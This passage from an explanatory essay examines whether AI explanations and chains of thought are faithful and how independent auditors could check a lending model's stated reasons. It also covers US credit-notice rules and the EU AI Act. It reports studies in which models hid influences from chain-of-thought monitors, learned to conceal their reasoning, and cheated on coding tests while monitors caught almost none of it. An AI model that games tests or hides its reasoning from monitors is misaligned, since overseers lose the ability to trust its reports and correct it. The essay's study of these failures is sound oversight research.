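Other results fit this distinction. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, gave seven reasoning models prompts that either told them to act on an irrelevant detail and hide it, or mentioned the detail in passing. When the prompt told the models to use the detail, a monitor caught 60 to 94 percent of the changed decisions, because the models tended to repeat the instruction in their reasoning. When the prompt only mentioned the detail, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the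 four kinds of task. When the model had to piece the detail together from scattered facts, detection in one task rose from 12 to 51 percent.

Ordinary, well-meant instructions made detection less likely. In one task, an instruction to focus on practical matters or to begin confidently could reduce detection from 16 to 5 percent, while the irrelevant detail kept changing decisions. A lender that told its model to discuss only financial factors might get a cleaner explanation of the same biased decision.

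### What training does to the reasoning text

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, point out that training shapes a chain of thought to produce answers that earn rewards, while a monitor uses the text for a different purpose. Nothing guarantees that the text will suit both. Rewarding short reasoning can remove steps that a monitor needs. Penalizing a model when a monitor flags its reasoning can remove the flagged text without changing the behavior. Models have also learned to conceal their reasoning after training on documents that only described monitoring and its consequences.

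Training for correct answers does not reliably help either. Young cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that when training led models to exploit flaws in their tasks, the chains of thought included any mention of this less than 2 percent of the time. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reasoning sometimes becomes easier to monitor during such training, but that this depends heavily on the training data.

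Anwar and colleagues propose a separate training stage to repair the damage. The model writes several chains of thought for one prompt, each followed by an output. It gets a higher reward when an output is much more likely after its own chain of thought than after the others. If a rejection has a probability of 0.9 after one chain of thought and 0.5 on average, that chain of thought supplies log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.85, bits of information about the decision. A penalty for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought discourages the model from developing a private code.

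They tried this on a coding model that had learned to cheat on tests without revealing it. Before the repair, the model cheated 86.3 percent of the time, and a monitor that read only its reasoning caught 1.4 percent of the cheating. Afterward, it cheated 26.6 percent of the time, and the monitor caught 37.4 percent. Rewarding longer reasoning achieved much less. After the repair, the model's reasoning also more often described the method that the program actually used. Nobody yet knows how well the improvement survives further training.

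This method rewards a model for making its output predictable, so it is better suited to monitoring what the model is about to do than to finding out why. A chain of thought that cites the lack of a steady job as a problem makes a rejection very easy to predict, so it would earn a high reward even if informal writing had prompted the model to cite it.

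## Who should set the variables used for checking

If an AI says in its chain of thought that it rejected an applicant for lacking a steady job, someone who wants to check whether the job mattered has to choose which features of the application to change. Choosing these test variables is a separate power from choosing the words of the explanation.

A party that chooses the variables for both the explanation and the check can pick tests that its explanation is bound to pass. Suppose a lender explains that its model approves people with steady jobs, then tests this by changing only income and debts. The explanation implies that neither change should affect approval, and neither does, so it passes every test even though the lender never varied job steadiness. The lender could also change a factor in a misleading way, such as by raising the model's "financial stability" score instead of improving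 an applicant's actual finances. The checker therefore needs to control both which factors are changed and how they are changed.

Dividing the powers also frees the explaining AI to use any terms, including new words, as long as people can work out from them what should happen when each test factor changes. An explanation that implies nothing about a factor hasn't passed the test on that factor.

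### Factors that nobody thought of

A checker can test only factors that somebody has thought of. If writing style isn't on the list, nobody will rewrite the letters in a different style to test it. But even an incomplete list can expose a false reason. If a checker changes applicants' jobs and no decision changes, the checker can reject the claim that the model decides by job, without knowing what it uses instead.

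A reason that is true but incomplete is harder to catch. Suppose the model approves only the 450 of the thousand applicants who both have a steady job and write formally. Its explanation mentions only jobs, and the checker's list contains only income, debts and jobs. Changing whether an applicant has a steady job flips the decision for all 500 formal writers, so the stated reason looks sound.

The checker can then copy all the listed factors at once, giving each rejected applicant the income, debts and job of an approved one and leaving the rest of the application unchanged. The model now approves the 50 formal writers who had no steady job, but it still rejects the other 500. These 500 match an approved applicant on every listed factor, so something else must be affecting the decision. The test works even if steady jobs and formal writing always occur together among real applicants.

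Copying does not identify the missing factor, and it can't detect a factor that is the same in every application in the sample, such as a rare phrase that nobody used. The objection is therefore strongest for unusual situations, where a list is most likely to be incomplete and ordinary applications are least likely to reveal the omission.

### Naming the target first

A checker also has to know what the explanation is supposed to be right about. Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that researchers should specify this *explanatory target* before crediting a language model with explaining a decision.

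Wang writes about models that explain people's choices. The target of the explanation could be a preference, a decision rule, the information a person used, the process they went through, an influence from their situation, or a difference between groups of people. Each target requires different evidence.

Suppose someone refuses a coin toss that would win them $110 or lose them $100. A model's explanation is that the person is especially sensitive to losses, but a general dislike of risk would explain the refusal just as well. Researchers could offer the same person a choice between a guaranteed $100 and a coin toss for $210 or nothing. The outcomes differ by the same amounts as before, but none is a loss. Someone who mainly dislikes losses should be more willing to take this toss, while someone who dislikes risk in general would probably refuse again.

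Without a target, a model could mention losses, attention and social norms, then get credit for whichever later fit the data. Wang also wants researchers to rule out weaker alternatives, use evidence suited to the target, and limit their conclusions to the tasks and people they tested. One weaker alternative is a system that predicts a choice and then attaches a plausible reason from a psychology textbook. If that system would pass the same tests, passing them is not evidence of an explanation.

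Some of Wang's opponents would call a rationale an explanation if it helps someone understand or contest a decision. Wang accepts this use of the word, but credits an account with explaining a decision only if it tracks what produced the decision. Other opponents point out that people are unreliable about their own reasons too. In one experiment Wang cites, people gave convincing reasons for choices the researchers had secretly altered. Wang replies that this is why psychologists test such reports before relying on them, which seems right.

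The argument also applies to a model's own decisions, which are easier to test because researchers can rerun a model on as many edited inputs as they like. For the lender, the target could be the features that would each change the model's decision if changed alone. If the target were instead the differences between approved and rejected applicants, the job rule would be a good answer, since it fits 90 percent of the decisions. Whoever sets the target can therefore determine the result before anyone runs a test, so whoever has the power to check should also choose the target.

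### The reasons American lenders must give

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the Act's detailed rules (Regulation B), those reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant wouldn't understand what it has to do with credit.

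This comes close to legally requiring faithfulness, but the notice can be very brief. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary also suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

The lender also has some choice over how to select the reasons. The commentary accepts two methods, as well as others with similar results. One looks for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, and the other compares the applicant with everyone who applied. These invented scores show how the methods can disagree:

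| | Points for employment | Points for debts |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicant | 20 | 30 |
| Average of people who just passed | 40 | 45 |
| Average of all applicants | 35 | 50 |

The applicant is 20 points short on employment and 15 on debts compared with people who just passed, but 15 short on employment and 20 on debts compared with all applicants. A lender that gave only the largest gap as its reason could therefore name either factor, depending on the comparison. Both methods also work only if the system scores each factor separately. A language model that reads a whole letter doesn't do this, so someone would first have to choose the factors.

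Lenders can use a standard checklist, but only if it includes their real reasons. The sample form in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* has 23 reasons and a space for others. None of the 23 concerns writing style, but the invented lender could not tick "temporary or irregular employment" instead, because under the appendix a lender does not comply by ticking the closest reason. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

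The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) applied this rule to AI. If an algorithm rejected someone because of their profession, the reason "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender believed that profession predicted income. An earlier circular had confirmed that lenders must give reasons even when they use complex algorithms.

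The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, so lenders and courts can no longer treat these examples as the agency's current guidance. But the 2023 circular had quoted the rule about the closest reason from Regulation B, which the withdrawal did not change. The rule was still in the copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile last checked on August 24, 2026. A standard checklist is therefore still not enough when it omits the real reason.

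### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the EU's AI Act gives people a right to ask for an explanation when an organization bases a decision affecting them on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must then explain the AI's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right has exceptions, and it doesn't apply where other EU law already provides it.

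Article 86 requires the explanation to be "clear and meaningful" but, unlike the American rules, doesn't expressly require it to name the factors actually used. A court might read such a requirement into those words. A manual for the Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs (2025) notes that the article lacks detailed instructions on how companies should comply.

It is unclear whether a rejected borrower can use Article 86 yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that year postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for credit assessment.

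The amending text from the Council of the EU (2026) postpones the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so a borrower could argue that the right it grants already applies. The lender could reply that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed.

A transitional rule may help the lender more. If a high-risk system was already in use before the postponed date, the Act generally applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. A private lender that keeps its current model unchanged may therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

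Neither Article 86 nor the American commentary lets a rejected applicant name a factor and demand a test of it. The lender writes the explanation and, unless a regulator or court steps in, also decides how to check it.

### Who else could choose the tests

Several parties could take over the second power, and each has different knowledge and interests.

| Party | What it knows | What it may want to hide | What it would probably miss |
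|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training data, the model's internals and its past failures | Faults that could delay a release or lead to lawsuits | Things its engineers take for granted |
| Second AI model | A wide range of possible factors | Faults in a related model, if its training rewards that | Blind spots it shares with the first model |
| Domain experts, such as loan officers | Which factors should matter | Bias in their own past decisions, if the model learned from them | Factors that seem irrelevant to their work |
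| Outside auditors | Problems they have seen at other companies | Findings that could cost them a client | Anything their contract or access excludes |
| Regulators | The law, complaints and patterns across companies | Their own failure to act earlier | New factors that their rules don't mention |
| People affected | Their own circumstances | Facts that count against them | Patterns across many decisions |

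The developer knows the most about the AI and usually has the largest stake in the results. For example, Anthropic traced Claude's unexpected Russian replies to mistranslated training data, which an outsider might not have been able to examine. The developer should therefore have to share the factors it has found, but should not be allowed to limit the tests to them.

Using a second model is the easiest way to get new ideas for variables. When Arcuschin and colleagues used one to propose candidate factors, it found that formal tone affected loan decisions, which nobody had thought to test. But whoever chooses the second model and writes its instructions also influences what it finds. If the developer does both, using a second model doesn't really divide control over the variables.

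Experts are good at naming factors that a model should not use, as the law students did with race and gender. Letting them remove factors is riskier, because they may rule out one that matters, as the imagined expert did with knees in the robot experiment. Rejected applicants may notice things that experts overlook, such as that English is their second language, but each applicant usually sees only one decision.

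An auditor's independence depends partly on who hires them. Under the text from the Council of the EU, the EU's AI Office can order companies to provide access to their systems and explain them, and it can appoint independent auditors. It can also recover its supervision costs from companies that have broken the rules. This is better than having developers hire their own auditors, but the office's powers cover only some AI systems and exclude certain ones provided by financial institutions, so the invented lender could well be exempt.

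A sensible arrangement would let every party add factors but let none remove them. An auditor chosen by a regulator would set the target, the edits and the statistical threshold. This argument is based on the parties' incentives, because the experiments on explanations have not compared these six parties as checkers. The drawback is that every added factor creates another chance of a false alarm.

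### A check of the lender's model

Suppose an auditor checks the lender's explanation as follows:

1. Before reading the explanation, the auditor writes down the target, 20 factors, the edit for each factor and the statistical threshold. Someone who has already read about steady jobs may think only of similar factors.
2. An independent reader works out what the explanation implies for each factor. If a term is ambiguous, the reader questions separate copies of the model, as in cross-examination. As with the replacement reconstructor for autoencoders, an outsider is less likely to share a private code with the explainer.
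3. The auditor changes each factor alone in 2,000 applications and counts how many decisions flip in each direction. If the explanation names a factor that isn't on the list, the auditor tests that too.
4. The auditor compares the results with the stated reasons. A named factor that changes nothing counts against the explanation, as does an unnamed factor that changes decisions.
5. The auditor copies all the listed factors from approved applications to rejected ones, to see whether anything else matters.
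6. A second party reads the explanation and the results, and searches for factors outside the list.

The original lender's model always gives the same answer to the same application, so editing a harmless factor never flips a decision. But many language models vary their answers, so decisions can flip even when the edited factor is harmless. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 decisions flip after each edit. If the factor is harmless, about 100 should flip in each direction. At the 5 percent level, the auditor calls a factor influential if a harmless one would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one at most 5 percent of the time.

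With 20 harmless factors, the auditor should expect 20 × 0.05 = 1 false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, so a perfectly faithful explanation would fail the check more often than not.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across all 20 tests to at most 5 percent.

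However, a stricter threshold misses more real effects. Suppose one factor raises the approval rate by 2 percentage points. On average, 120 decisions flip toward approval and 80 toward rejection, a difference of 40. The auditor needs a difference of about 28 at the 5 percent level, but about 43 after the correction. The chance of detecting the effect falls from roughly 80 percent to roughly 40 percent. Effects of this size are realistic, because the unmentioned factors that Arcuschin and colleagues found in loan decisions changed approval rates by 1.5 to 6 points.

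The auditor could restore the 80 percent chance of detecting the 2-point effect by testing about 3,800 applications per factor, or 76,000 in total. It would usually take fewer applications to test all 20 factors at the 5 percent level and then retest only those that look influential, using 4,000 new applications each. A harmless factor has a 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 chance of failing both tests by accident, the same as the corrected threshold. The retest would detect the 2-point effect about 98 percent of the time, so the chance of detecting it in both tests is still nearly 80 percent. If two factors need a retest, the total is 48,000 applications.

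The second party's findings also need to be tested on new applications. If the party tries 200 factors on the same data and none has a real effect, about ten will still look influential at the 5 percent level. It should therefore search one set of applications and give the auditor its best candidates to test on another. If it finds a pattern it can't name, it can supply pairs of applications that differ only in that pattern for the auditor to test.

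Suppose the auditor's 20 factors include steady jobs but not writing style. In the original lender's case, changing any of the 20 factors leaves every decision the same, so the stated reason is false. The 500 rejected applications are still rejected after the auditor replaces all their listed factors with those from approved applications, so the real reason is not on the list. The second party compares the letters and suggests that formality is the reason. The auditor then takes 1,000 new letters, rewrites the formal ones informally and the informal ones formally, and every decision flips.

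Under the American rules, the lender could no longer tick "temporary or irregular employment". It would have to write something like "informal writing style" in the space for other reasons. It might also have to defend using that factor. The same law prohibits discrimination by national origin, and a preference for formal English could disadvantage immigrants.
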